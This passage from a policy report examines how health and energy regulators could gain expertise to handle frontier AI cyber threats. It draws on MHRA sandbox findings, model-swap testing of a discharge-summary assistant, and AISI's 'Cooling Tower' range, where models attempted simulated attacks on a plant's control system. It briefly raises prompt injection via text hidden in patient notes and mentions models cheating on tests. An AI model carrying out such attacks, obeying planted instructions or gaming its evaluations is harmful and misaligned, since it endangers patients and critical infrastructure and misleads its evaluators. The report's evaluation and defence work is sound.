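A hospital that buys a frontier model could demand the same contract terms as a bank, but its regulators must judge medical safety as well as resilience to attack. They must decide whether a general-purpose model is safe enough for medical advice or clinical work, and whether medical device law covers it. They must also judge whether hospitals and connected devices, such as infusion pumps and scanners, can withstand attackers who use AI. When a developer replaces a model with a newer one, someone has to work out whether the evidence about the old model still applies.

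### What clinical trial experts can and cannot judge

Health regulators employ many people who understand clinical trials, including how to choose a fair comparison, how many patients a study needs, and how to tell a real effect from chance. This helps them judge whether an AI tool is good for patients, but a trial normally tests a fixed product for a stated use. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that Lawrence Tallon, chief executive of the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that his agency's approach assumes a very long development time. AI developers work much faster than that.

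Deciding whether a chatbot is a medical device takes a lawyer, a clinician and someone who knows how language models behave. In Britain the answer depends mainly on the product's intended purpose, meaning what its manufacturer wants people to use it for. A company that sells a chatbot for general use may therefore stay outside device law even if many customers ask it about chest pain.

Labels are a poor guide to what a product does. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a workshop in which participants gave weight to disclaimers when they discussed products in the abstract, but looked mainly at function once they saw concrete examples. They accepted general diet advice from a weight-loss product as wellness support, but thought the product looked more like a medical device when it explained a user's own test results.

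Health regulators need security engineers to judge the risk of attacks. A clinical trial measures how a treatment works across a group of patients, but an attacker looks for the one unprotected pump or supplier, so good average security offers little reassurance. Regulators also need hospital engineers, who know how long a ward can manage without a device while it is being repaired.

To review a model update, regulators need evaluation engineers, who can run the old and new versions on the same cases, and clinicians, who can tell which differences matter. A change outside the model can matter as much. DeepX Health, which makes a tool for sorting possible skin cancers by urgency, explored with the MHRA whether clinicians could gradually stop confirming its results. That would make the tool's mistakes more likely to reach patients, even though the model would stay the same.

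### The FDA's inside and outside experts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) opened its Digital Health Center of Excellence in September 2020. The centre is a small-scale shared technical service within one regulator. It advises the agency's device reviewers on software and AI, so each review team does not need its own specialist.

In October 2023 the FDA announced a Digital Health Advisory Committee of outside experts, which first met 13 months later to discuss devices that use generative AI. In November 2025 it discussed AI for mental health. The committee can examine hard questions in public, but federal rules normally require 15 days' notice of a meeting, and the FDA does not have to follow the committee's advice. The agency's Network of Experts would be more useful in the first week of a shock. Device staff can use it to put scientific questions to vetted members of outside professional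 organisations, who explain the science and leave policy to the FDA.

An agency still needs staff who know what to ask, and the FDA has had trouble keeping them. In February 2025 the government dismissed many probationary employees, including some who reviewed AI devices, and within days asked some of them to return. Probationary employees are mostly recent recruits, so such cuts fall hardest on newly hired specialists. That spring the health department also began cutting about 3,500 FDA jobs, although it promised to spare product reviewers and inspectors.

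The FDA has at least set out what it wants from manufacturers on security, in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). This guidance came out two months before the Mythos announcement and replaced a version that was only seven months old. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it recommends that manufacturers try to break into their own devices, list the software components inside them and make the devices quick to repair. But the guidance is not binding, and it deals largely with what companies submit before a device goes on sale, so it does much less for devices already in use, such as a ten-year-old pump on a ward.

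Government contractors can supply some of the missing expertise. Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues (2026) wrote the study *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis* for the US government at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, with help from device manufacturers, hospitals, consultants and security companies. A regulator would struggle to employ all these kinds of people itself.

### What the AI Airlock taught the MHRA

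The MHRA's main way of learning about AI is the AI Airlock, a sandbox in which the agency and companies explore how device rules apply to new products. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and produced four case studies, which the MHRA published that October in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The second phase took another year and covered seven products chosen from 51 applications. The MHRA published the results in June and July 2026.

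One of the seven, TORTUS, listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes. Without safeguards, about 39% of its real-world notes showed signs of content beyond the product's intended purpose, compared with about 20% with safeguards. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), one safeguard, which removes invented content, cut the share of passages that strayed from the intended purpose by 86% in simulation (from 2.2% to 0.3%) but by only 55% in real use (from 2.9% to 1.3%).

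Another safeguard, which blocks attempts to manipulate the model, worked well in simulation but made no significant difference in real use, because clinicians rarely tried to manipulate the model. The safeguard could still help against a real attacker, but an ordinary clinical study probably wouldn't show that benefit, which is a good reason to have a security engineer read the results too.

Other companies had trouble deciding what to measure. Octopath, a tool that examines tissue samples for cancer, was described in a workshop exercise as detecting about 91% of relevant cases overall, but its performance varied noticeably from week to week. Eye2Gene suggests which gene is causing a patient's inherited eye disease. Genetic tests are inconclusive in more than 40% of such cases, so its developers often have no correct answer to use in detecting a decline in its accuracy. Workshop participants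 thought Eye2Gene's plan for managing updates needed much more detail.

It is less clear how much MHRA staff learned about testing. The companies ran all the tests, while the MHRA helped frame the questions and advised on methods. Woodnewton, a research agency that evaluated the second phase, found that the MHRA had built its capability, but also reported calls for more technical AI staff within the programme. Participants most wanted clearer guidance. The Airlock's technical experts thought testing should take six to twelve months, but companies were in the programme for six months in total.

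The Airlock is therefore better suited to training staff and improving rules than to handling a capability shock. One case study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5 by the time the MHRA published the study in July 2026. The health department has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026. The MHRA could use part of that money to keep two or three evaluation engineers on call.

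### A year of work by the national commission

The MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents did not think current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People chose whether to respond, so this figure does not measure public opinion.

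The commission's central proposal is staged authorisation, in which a new AI product would start under close supervision and gain fuller permission once it had performed well in use. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) says the commission also wants continuous monitoring of AI devices and stronger enforcement powers for the agency. This approach would suit models that change after approval, but only if the MHRA and hospitals have people who can read the monitoring data. The government has promised a response, and some of the changes may need new law.

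The commission also found that many companies declare their own AI products to be Class I, the lowest-risk class of device, so regulators know little about the risks. Device law does not cover some products at all. In 2026 the MHRA confirmed that a voice tool is not a medical device if its only purpose is to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters, or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A hospital that buys one has to judge its safety largely on its own.

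### How the health sector responded to Mythos

The commission's main recommendations are about AI that patients and clinicians use, and a year-long inquiry was too slow to help hospitals prepare for Mythos Preview. Industry bodies gave the clearest public response. Health-ISAC, which health organisations use to exchange security warnings, published a bulletin with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics on 12 May 2026, 35 days after Anthropic's announcement. Health-ISAC's *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026) predicted that Chinese companies would match the model within six to twelve months.

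This was three days before the UK's financial authorities published their joint statement, so the health sector was not slow by that measure. But the US Treasury had called in bank chiefs on the day of the announcement, and British authorities were talking to banks within five days. Health-ISAC also cannot compel hospitals to act. Public sources reveal less about how health regulators themselves responded, and some of their work with hospitals may be confidential.

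In Health-ISAC's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes*, its chief executive, Denise Anderson, told hospitals to repair flaws faster and plan how to take devices offline during repairs. Her colleague Errol Weiss was most worried about rapid, coordinated outages that would disrupt care across a large area. If one hospital loses its systems, ambulances can go to the next one, but not if an attack hits hospitals across the whole region.

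The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Q2 2026 Report* (2026) seems less urgent. The council's cyber security group has 473 private member organisations. Between April and June, the group published guides to AI suppliers and AI governance, and some of its leaders attended a classified briefing on a hacking campaign known as "Typhoon". The report does not mention Mythos, though the group planned to publish a guide in August on using AI in cyber defence.

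Hospitals also got the model later than JPMorganChase. Their technology chiefs complained that healthcare seemed to be missing from Project Glasswing's list of partners, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Awesome Capital's *Health systems said to welcome Anthropic cybersecurity collaboration* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended the programme to healthcare on 2 June, eight weeks after announcing it. Some hospitals were already planning for the worst. An executive at Corewell Health in Michigan said it was assuming that such models would become widely available, and was preparing to recover from attacks as well as prevent them.

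### Why no one could send hospitals the ECB's letter

The European Central Bank could write to 110 lenders because it supervises all of them and can inspect their systems. Responsibility for a hospital's infusion pumps is much more divided. In England, the manufacturer writes the software repair and the MHRA oversees the manufacturer. The hospital decides when to install the repair, and the Care Quality Commission inspects the hospital. The MHRA may not know how many wards have installed a repair, and a care inspector may not know that a pump in use has dangerous software.

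American responsibilities are split too. The FDA regulates devices, while the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) sets conditions for hospitals that receive federal health money. The think tank FDD (2026) notes that CMS does not oversee every hospital. The federal government had also weakened some links between these bodies and industry. According to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the government abolished a council where officials and critical industries worked together, cut resources at the US cybersecurity agency and reorganised the health department. Officials resumed discussions with the sector late in 2025, only a few months before Mythos appeared.

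Tight budgets and old equipment make the problem worse. FDD attributes part of hospitals' weakness to chronic underinvestment. A bank can usually repair a server overnight, but a hospital may have to wait for a device manufacturer to test a repair and then find a spare machine for the patient. An order to fix everything within two weeks could therefore do harm if it took too many machines out of use at once.

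Before the next shock, health authorities could agree which of them will lead. The lead body would need a single list of contacts at hospitals, device manufacturers and the national cyber agency, and permission to combine their information. It could then ask every hospital the same few questions, such as how many devices have a known serious flaw and how long the hospital could treat patients without its network. Hospitals can answer these without knowing about frontier models, but judging which flaws attackers can now exploit takes that knowledge, which the lead body could get from AISI, its American counterpart or a security engineer on loan.

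### When a hospital assistant's model changes overnight

Suppose thirty hospitals use an AI assistant that turns a patient's notes into a discharge summary. Overnight, the cloud supplier replaces the underlying model with a newer one. The screen looks the same the next day, but all the evidence about the assistant's safety comes from the old model.

NHS England tested a planned version of this change in the Airlock. Its Safe Summarisation tool extracts exact quotations from the notes, then uses them to write a four-section summary. The team replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran the new version on two weeks of synthetic notes. The team had specified in advance that no measure should become significantly worse, and that the summaries should become more complete and better supported by the notes.

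The new summaries were more complete and concise but harder to read, and were not significantly better supported by the notes. The new model failed by its own criteria, although a doctor might reasonably prefer it. NHS England concluded that automatic measures could detect the swap, but people still had to judge what the differences meant.

The team used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two sets of scores. If F(x) is the share of summaries that score x or less, the test finds the largest gap between the old and new models:

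D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

With n summaries from each model, the gap is statistically significant at the usual 95% level when D is more than about 1.36 × √(2/n). This threshold is 0.19 for 100 summaries and 0.03 for 5,000, so even a trivial difference can be statistically significant if the sample is large enough. If the new model omits a serious allergy from one summary in 500, that error alone changes D by at most 0.002, so the test would almost certainly miss it.

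Reading summaries at random would not help much either. A clinician who checked 100 would have only an 18% chance of finding such an error, and would need to check about 1,500 for a 95% chance. In the first week, the clinician would do better to choose difficult cases, such as patients with allergies, conflicting doses or several similar medicines. NHS England also recommended checking notes about overdoses and self-harm, because the old model was more likely to refuse sensitive material and the new one might include it.

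NHS England also worked with clinicians to write 49 questions that a good summary should answer. An AI model answers each question from the full notes and again from the summary, and software compares the answers. If the notes contain an answer and the summary does not, the score is zero. A regulator could use this method within days, but a person should check the results. When NHS England added an invented disease to the notes, its automatic measures missed the change, partly because the grading model could not recognize the disease either.

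| What the regulator must ask in the first week | Who can answer | Evidence that would justify restricting use |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is running, where, and since when? | Manufacturer, cloud supplier, hospitals' computer logs | Nobody can tell which patients' summaries the new model wrote |
| Is the assistant a medical device, and did an agreed plan allow the change? | The regulator's device specialists and, for higher-risk devices, the body that certified it | The assistant now does work that its evidence never covered |
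| What did the manufacturer test before the switch? | Manufacturer's evaluation engineers | No comparison of the two models on realistic notes |
| Does the new model omit or invent anything that affects treatment? | Clinicians and independent evaluation engineers | Repeated serious errors, or one that shows a dangerous pattern |
| Are staff still checking the summaries? | Hospitals, from editing records and a test with planted errors | Staff approve summaries that contain dangerous mistakes |
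| Can text hidden in a patient's notes control the assistant? | Security engineers, possibly from AISI | An outsider can make it reveal or change records |
| Can hospitals return to the old model or write summaries by hand? | Manufacturer, cloud supplier, ward managers | None by itself, but the answer determines how quickly hospitals can stop |

The regulator should get the logs and warn hospitals on the first day, then spend the next few days comparing the models. It has options between doing nothing and a complete ban. If summaries are only harder to read, hospitals can keep the assistant while the manufacturer fixes it. If the new model sometimes leaves out allergies, doctors could copy the allergy list directly from the patient's record, and hospitals should stop using the assistant wherever doctors cannot do this reliably. If an outsider can change patient records, every hospital should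 disconnect the assistant immediately.

Clinicians in the Airlock acknowledged that they could not guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription, so the regulator should compare the new model's errors with those of busy doctors. It should also give more weight to errors that could kill someone than to spelling mistakes. Records of how much doctors edit the summaries can help, but fewer edits may mean either that the summaries have improved or that doctors have stopped reading them carefully.

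NHS England's team would be an obvious source of evaluation engineers for the MHRA because it has already built the tests. But the team should not judge its own product, so the MHRA would also need a university or an independent testing company on call.

The MHRA may also have little power over the change. Draft UK regulations from 2026 would let some manufacturers agree future updates in advance, but they exclude Class I devices, and NHS England intends to certify its tool as Class I. If the assistant is not a medical device, the decision to stop using it falls mainly to the hospitals. Their contracts should require notice of model changes and access to the old version for at least 90 days after a switch. Without that access, neither the hospital nor a regulator can run the two models side by side, and doctors would have to write the summaries by hand if the new model proved dangerous.

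## What energy regulators need and where they can get it

A power plant can't run for long without the computers that control its equipment, whereas doctors can go back to writing summaries by hand if a hospital's AI assistant fails. An energy regulator therefore needs people who understand industrial control systems as well as people who understand AI models, and very few people understand both.

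### Office networks and control systems

An energy company has an office network, or information technology (IT), that handles email, bills and records, and control systems, or operational technology (OT), that run physical equipment. In a plant's cooling system, for example, a sensor measures the water temperature, and a small industrial computer compares the reading with the temperature engineers have set. If the water is too warm, the computer speeds up a pump or opens a valve. The computer repeats this check many times a second while an operator watches on a screen and can take over.

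An intruder in the office network can steal data or lock files, but one in the control network can stop the pump, or feed the operator false readings so that nobody notices it has stopped. Companies try to keep the two networks apart but seldom manage it completely, because managers want production figures and equipment makers connect from outside to do maintenance. Brown, Pham and colleagues (2025) warn in *ICS-SimLab* that control systems face more attacks as industry moves towards internet-connected services.

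An attack on a company's office computers alone can interrupt supply. In 2021 criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, and the company shut down the pipeline itself as a precaution.

### Why "patch faster" is not enough

Financial supervisors mostly told banks to fix software flaws faster. Crisanto and colleagues cite the Institute of International Finance, a trade body, which argues that firms should now install fixes outside their normal maintenance windows and accept more planned downtime. Bank customers can tolerate an hour without an app, but a plant operator may have to stop a turbine to install a fix, and on a cold evening the grid may have no other power to replace its output. Nuclear reactors typically stop to refuel only every 18 to 24 months.

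For some equipment, no software fix is available. SimSpace's *Securing Legacy OT in a Hyper-Connected World* describes operator screens in substations that could be running on systems Microsoft stopped supporting years ago. SimSpace sells cyber training, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but engineers did design much of this equipment to last for decades.

Where a repair exists, engineers have to check that the equipment still behaves safely once it is installed, even in very rare situations. A delay of a tenth of a second, harmless on an office computer, could matter a great deal in a protective relay, which disconnects a faulty power line before the fault damages other equipment.

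Even a fully patched control system can be easy to attack. Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol from 1979, lets a device obey commands without checking who sent them, so an attacker who reaches the device doesn't need a software flaw to control it. Tests such as ExploitGym, which measure how many flaws a model can exploit, therefore leave out an important part of the risk.

American rules already allow for some of this. Under the mandatory cyber standards for the more important parts of the grid, a company must look for new security patches at least every 35 days. It then has another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a plan for reducing the risk another way. That flexibility is sensible, but together the two steps can take 70 days, which is a long time if attackers can study a patch and exploit the flaw within a day. A regulator could shorten the time allowed for the alternative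 protection and leave the installation date to the engineers. A company might have two days to cut off outside access to a vulnerable turbine controller and until the next planned shutdown to patch it.

Regulators need a plant engineer to decide what counts as adequate protection. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, which shut down equipment when conditions become dangerous. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. An AI specialist could spend weeks testing whether a model can write malicious code for such a controller and never think to ask about the key. A plant engineer, though, might dismiss the risk of such an attack because it used to require a rare team of experts, without knowing how much of that expertise a model can now supply.

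### What happened in "Cooling Tower"

The best public evidence on whether an AI model can attack a power plant comes from AISI's cyber range "Cooling Tower". In a seven-step attack, the model has to get from an ordinary office network into the control network of a simulated plant, then send commands that disrupt the cooling system. Crisanto and colleagues report that a human expert would need about 15 hours. That averages a little over two hours per step, compared with less than 40 minutes on AISI's simulated company network.

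Mythos Preview failed when AISI first tested it in April 2026. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the office part of the range, so the failure did not show that it was bad at attacking control systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 also stalled there.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 had completed it in none. (Crisanto and colleagues again attribute the GPT-5.5 result to GPT-5.5-Cyber.) An energy regulator reassured by the April failure would have been wrong within weeks, although the model's name hadn't changed. Regulators should therefore ask which version of a model a result describes.

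Three successes against none is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is the better model. If both models were equally capable and had three successes between them in ten attempts each, one or the other would have all three about one time in five.

The newer results are harder to interpret. In July, Anthropic published AISI's findings on an early version of Claude Opus 5 in the model's system card. Opus 5 captured three of the range's five flags on its best attempts but never completed the attack. Mythos 5 had not completed it either, so Mythos Preview was still the only model that had. Yet Opus 5 completed the simulated attack on a company in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with the 6 of 10 that AISI had reported for Mythos Preview in May.

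Skill in office networks may therefore not carry over fully to control systems. Chance could also explain the result. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, but at 11%, the low end of the plausible range for Mythos Preview, this would happen about 31% of the time.

AISI drew no strong conclusion about what Opus 5 could do to control systems. It had not announced a newer control-system result by late October, and there appear to be no public results for models released since Opus 5. The public evidence on energy is therefore several months older than the models that attackers may soon have.

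These tests show that a model can plan and carry out an entire attack, from an office computer to physical disruption, in a small simulated plant. But, as on AISI's simulated company network, the models started with a foothold and faced no active defenders. In a real plant, an operator might notice the temperature and open a valve by hand, or a separate safety system might shut the plant down before any damage. The 3 in 10 figure therefore does not measure Mythos Preview's chance of disabling a real power station.

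The tests could also understate the danger. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* indicates that more computing would probably have helped the model here too. A real attacker could have a control engineer guide the model past the steps where it gets stuck, and could try many plants until one attack worked.

In April, both models got stuck in the office part of the range, so neither got to try attacking the control system. Regulators should therefore ask every company how an intruder could get from an employee's laptop to the control network, and have an engineer check the answer on site.

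### Who has the expertise and who has the power

Most people who understand control systems work for energy companies, equipment makers, laboratories and cyber agencies, but other bodies hold most of the power to make companies act.

| Body | Power over energy companies | What it can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, FERC (US) | Orders and approves grid reliability standards, can impose fines | Grid engineering and legal authority |
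| North American Electric Reliability Corporation, NERC | Writes and enforces those standards, issues alerts | Analysis of grid failures |
| NERC's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC | None | Threat reports from companies and government |
| Department of Energy (US) | Can issue orders in a grid security emergency | Funding, intelligence, access to laboratories |
| National laboratories (US) | None | Test equipment, control engineers, security researchers |
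| Ofgem (Great Britain) | Licenses companies and enforces cyber rules with the energy department | Knowledge of networks and what security costs them |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation (Great Britain) | Licenses nuclear sites, can stop unsafe work | Inspectors who know the plants |
| National Cyber Security Centre, NCSC (UK) | None | Threat intelligence and control-system security advice |
| Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (EU) | Little direct power over companies | Coordination among national regulators |
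| ENTSO-E and the EU DSO Entity, the bodies for grid operators | None | Operators' engineering knowledge |
| EU Agency for Cybersecurity, ENISA | None | Cyber expertise and, since June 2026, access to Mythos |

NERC is unusual because it combines several of these roles. Ball (2025), who runs E-ISAC, told a congressional subcommittee that NERC develops and enforces standards, monitors the main power grid and trains industry staff. Companies might hesitate to report a weakness to an organisation that can penalise them, so NERC keeps E-ISAC separate from its enforcement work.

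FERC and NERC standards apply only to the large power plants and long-distance lines that make up the bulk power system. State regulators oversee most local networks. A small town's utility may have one person responsible for all its computers.

### How energy bodies responded to frontier AI

American energy regulators' most visible work on AI in 2025 and 2026 was about how much electricity it uses. In July 2024, data centres in Virginia drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid almost at once after a fault on a power line. The grid kept running, but a larger loss could have been dangerous. NERC set up a task force that autumn and then issued two alerts, and FERC ordered new standards in 2026.

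This experience will help with security too, since an attacker might deliberately cause the same kind of disturbance by switching off many data centres at once. IFP's *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* cites Mythos Preview as a reason for FERC to set security standards for data centres that connect to the grid. But a specialist in sudden changes in electricity demand may not be able to judge an AI cyber evaluation.

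Cyber agencies have done more on the use of AI inside control systems. In December 2025, the American and Australian agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It warns that a model of an industrial process can become less accurate as the plant changes, and that AI could bypass a safety procedure. An energy regulator can use this guidance to question a company that wants an AI agent to adjust its equipment, but it is much less useful for judging an attack from outside.

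After Mythos Preview, the US government concentrated on software flaws through Gold Eagle, which was to use models such as Mythos, according to S&P Global (2026). Plant engineers will still have to decide which of Gold Eagle's listed repairs they can install without a shutdown. Nozomi Networks complained in *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever* that control-system companies were largely missing from Anthropic's first group of partners. Nozomi sells security for such systems and would have gained from joining, but the launch partners were indeed mostly software, cloud and security companies.

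Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that British ministers wrote to businesses of all kinds in April 2026, urging boards to take cyber security seriously. The NCSC published advice with AISI on using frontier models for defence. Ofgem had issued guidance on AI in May 2025, but it dealt with energy companies' own use of the technology.

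None of Ofgem, FERC or the EU's energy agency appears to have published a statement like the one British financial authorities sent firms in May. NERC does not appear to have issued a public alert on attacks that use frontier models either. Some warnings may be confidential, since E-ISAC shares much of its information only with members.

### Standards, alerts and exercises

An energy regulator in the US has three main ways to prepare the industry, and they take very different amounts of time.

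| Method | How long it takes | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability standard | Usually years, including time to comply | Meet the standard or face penalties |
| Urgent NERC alert | A week for companies to acknowledge it, about three months for full answers | Reply, but NERC cannot fine them for ignoring the recommended actions |
| GridEx, the sector's main exercise | Held every two years after months of planning | Nothing, as participation is voluntary |

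FERC can set a deadline for NERC to write a standard. In 2026 it told NERC to file the first new or revised standards for data centres by 31 December, according to the law firm Willkie's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026). The order was fast, but its deadline still came 29 months after the incident in Virginia. FERC then has to approve the standards, and companies need time to comply. An earlier cyber standard, for detecting intruders already inside control networks, took longer. FERC ordered it in January 2023, approved it in June 2025 and gave even the grid's control centres until 2028 to comply.

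The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the frontier, so criminals would be able to download a model as capable as a restricted one long before a new standard dealt with it. Standards should therefore set lasting requirements, such as being able to run essential equipment after disconnecting it from the office network, that don't depend on what today's models can do.

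An alert is much quicker to send. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, the most urgent kind, titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). Companies had to acknowledge it by 11 May and answer 33 questions by August, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). The alert's seven "essential actions" were not mandatory.

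NERC took much longer to reach that point. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026), by NERC's chief engineer, lists the steps after the 2024 incident: a task force within three months, a published review after a year, and a lower-level alert after 14 months. The Level 3 alert came eight months after that. NERC therefore spent most of the delay understanding the problem and deciding what to recommend, and specialists on call could shorten that work.

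A useful alert about AI attacks could be much simpler than the one on data centres. NERC could ask each company how many control devices someone could reach from its office network, how quickly it can cut off equipment makers' remote access, and how long it can run the plant by hand. Engineers can answer these questions without knowing anything about AI. An AI specialist could help NERC decide how urgently it needs the answers.

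E-ISAC runs GridEx, an exercise in which power companies and government agencies respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks on the grid. It tests whether they can work together as they decide whom to call, what to disconnect and how to restore power. The most recent GridEx took place in November 2025, five months before the Mythos announcement. The next would normally be in November 2027, so a regulator that waited for it would lose the 19 months after the announcement.

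It could run a smaller exercise within weeks. A dozen people from a power company, its main equipment supplier, the regulator and a cyber agency could spend an afternoon discussing how they would respond if an AI agent had reached a substation's control network. They might discover that nobody knows who is allowed to disconnect the substation, though they wouldn't learn whether a model can carry out that attack. An alert and a small exercise can both come before a new standard, and their findings can show whether the industry needs one.

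### Could national laboratories do better than an AI institute?

American energy regulators can get help from the Department of Energy's national laboratories, a resource that bank supervisors lack. The laboratories have spent many years studying how computer attacks affect machinery. In 2007 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands that opened and closed its circuit breakers out of step with the grid. A team that has done this can tell commands that damage a machine from those that make it shut down safely.

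Laboratories can also build tests that are more realistic than a purely simulated network. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories had a good example years before Mythos. Its test range, which Neal (2020) describes, simulates the process that keeps the right amount of water in a nuclear plant's boiler and links it to the supporting computer networks. Real control equipment responds to the simulated plant, a design called "hardware-in-the-loop", so researchers can see how a cyber attack would change the water level without putting a reactor at risk. Brown and colleagues point out that testing on a working plant would be unrealistic and sometimes dangerous.

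Some laboratories have begun testing AI as well. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. In July 2026 the Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for AI models and agents in power systems and other control environments.

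The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two features of Stormbreaker that would suit a regulator. Testers can change one part of a scenario, such as the model's tools or the environment, and measure the effect. A regulator could use this to find out whether a particular defence stops an attack before making every company buy it. Testers can also make a scenario harder until the model fails, which would show how much protection is enough for now. A simple pass-or-fail test can't show that.

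The department announced Stormbreaker without results for any particular model, so it is too early to know how well it works. Its intended users include utilities, grid operators and technology providers, but the announcement does not mention regulators. The department also wants AI to help secure the energy sector, so the department could be slower to publicise a failure. Before relying on a laboratory's findings, a regulator should ask who paid for the test and whether the AI developer chose any of the test conditions.

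AISI and its American counterpart still have important advantages, including early access to some models and experience in spotting when a model has cheated on a test. A laboratory with an excellent replica of a substation could easily misread a test result if nobody there knew how to examine an AI agent's records.

On questions about physical equipment, the national laboratories would probably serve an energy regulator better than a general AI institute, but a joint test would be best. The institute would supply the model and examine its records, and the laboratory would supply the plant and judge the physical effects. They should run the attack once from the office network and once from inside the control network. "Cooling Tower" shows why the second run is necessary, because if a model gets stuck in the office network, the test reveals almost nothing about what it could do to a pump.

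FERC could start by borrowing one control engineer from a national laboratory through the IPA, the US secondment scheme, perhaps within weeks. That engineer could help design the joint test and teach FERC's staff what to look for in the results.

Britain has fewer laboratories of this kind, but it has AISI's range, the nuclear regulator's inspectors and the University of Strathclyde's Power Networks Demonstration Centre, where researchers test equipment on a real electricity network. Ofgem could ask AISI to rerun "Cooling Tower" from inside the control network, with one engineer from Strathclyde and one from a power company working alongside the testers. In the EU, the Commission's Joint Research Centre has laboratories for power grids, and ENISA has access to Mythos. National energy regulators could ask both bodies to work together now rather than wait for the evaluation capacity the EU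 plans to have in 2027.

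## What five earlier technology shocks show

Before frontier AI, regulators sometimes had to learn quickly about an unfamiliar technical danger. Official inquiries, audits and participants' accounts document five American cases well, and the regulator in each relied on a different source of expertise. Bank supervisors trained general examiners to deal with the Year 2000 computer problem, and market regulators built data tools after the Flash Crash of 2010. The FDA borrowed another agency's laboratory during the COVID-19 pandemic. The nuclear regulator put more inspectors inside power plants after the accident at Three Mile Island. The aviation regulator let Boeing's engineers do much of the work of approving the 737 MAX.

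### Year 2000: training general examiners

Programmers had long saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so in January 2000 many computers would treat the new year as 1900. A bank's systems might then miscalculate interest or block cash withdrawals. Five US agencies oversaw about 22,000 banks, savings institutions and credit unions, but had few examiners with technical skills. They wrote common inspection procedures, trained ordinary examiners to use them, and set institutions deadlines for each stage of the repairs.

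US financial regulators started late on the Year 2000 computer problem. Brock (1998) described their progress in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The regulators had warned chief executives in June 1996 but did not finish a first assessment of the industry until the end of 1997, several months behind GAO's recommended schedule. Three of the agencies reported that more than 5,000 institutions in total, most of them credit unions, were not doing enough.

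The inspection questions were also poor because they did not cover whether a bank had completed each stage of the work, and they used undefined phrases such as "well underway". The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) therefore had to return to more than 2,000 banks it had already examined, according to American Banker's *FDIC Under the Gun To Assess Bank Efforts On Year-2000 Bug Fast*. The agency also had fewer than 100 business days to examine more than 4,000 others. Ordinary examiners could inspect a bank's technical work, but they needed specialists to write good questions first.

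By the end of March 1999, the FDIC and state supervisors had completed a second round of Year 2000 inspections. The FDIC's chair, Tanoue (1999), gave Congress the results in *Status of Year 2000 Progress in the Banking and Financial Services Sector*. Of 5,867 institutions, 5,709 were rated satisfactory, 144 needed improvement and 14 were unsatisfactory. The FDIC had also examined 142 technology suppliers. It had completed 552 corrective actions, ranging from board resolutions to formal orders, and 488 of those institutions had since earned a satisfactory rating. Examiners then contacted every institution at least once every 90 days and visited the weaker ones in person.

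The agencies gave these ratings themselves, so the figures mainly show that banks did what examiners asked. The date change was an independent test, and American banks passed it with only minor faults.

People still disagree about how much of this was due to the preparations. A US Senate committee called its final report "Crisis Averted". Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia had spent far less and also avoided disaster. Defenders replied that these countries relied less on old computer systems and could use repairs that American companies had already developed. The fault was real. In January 2000, some shops that had not installed a software update charged customers' cards repeatedly.

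The examiners' contribution is even harder to determine, because banks had strong reasons of their own to fix the problem and there was no comparable group of unsupervised banks. The high rate of improvement after corrective actions suggests that inspections helped the weakest banks, but some of them would have caught up anyway.

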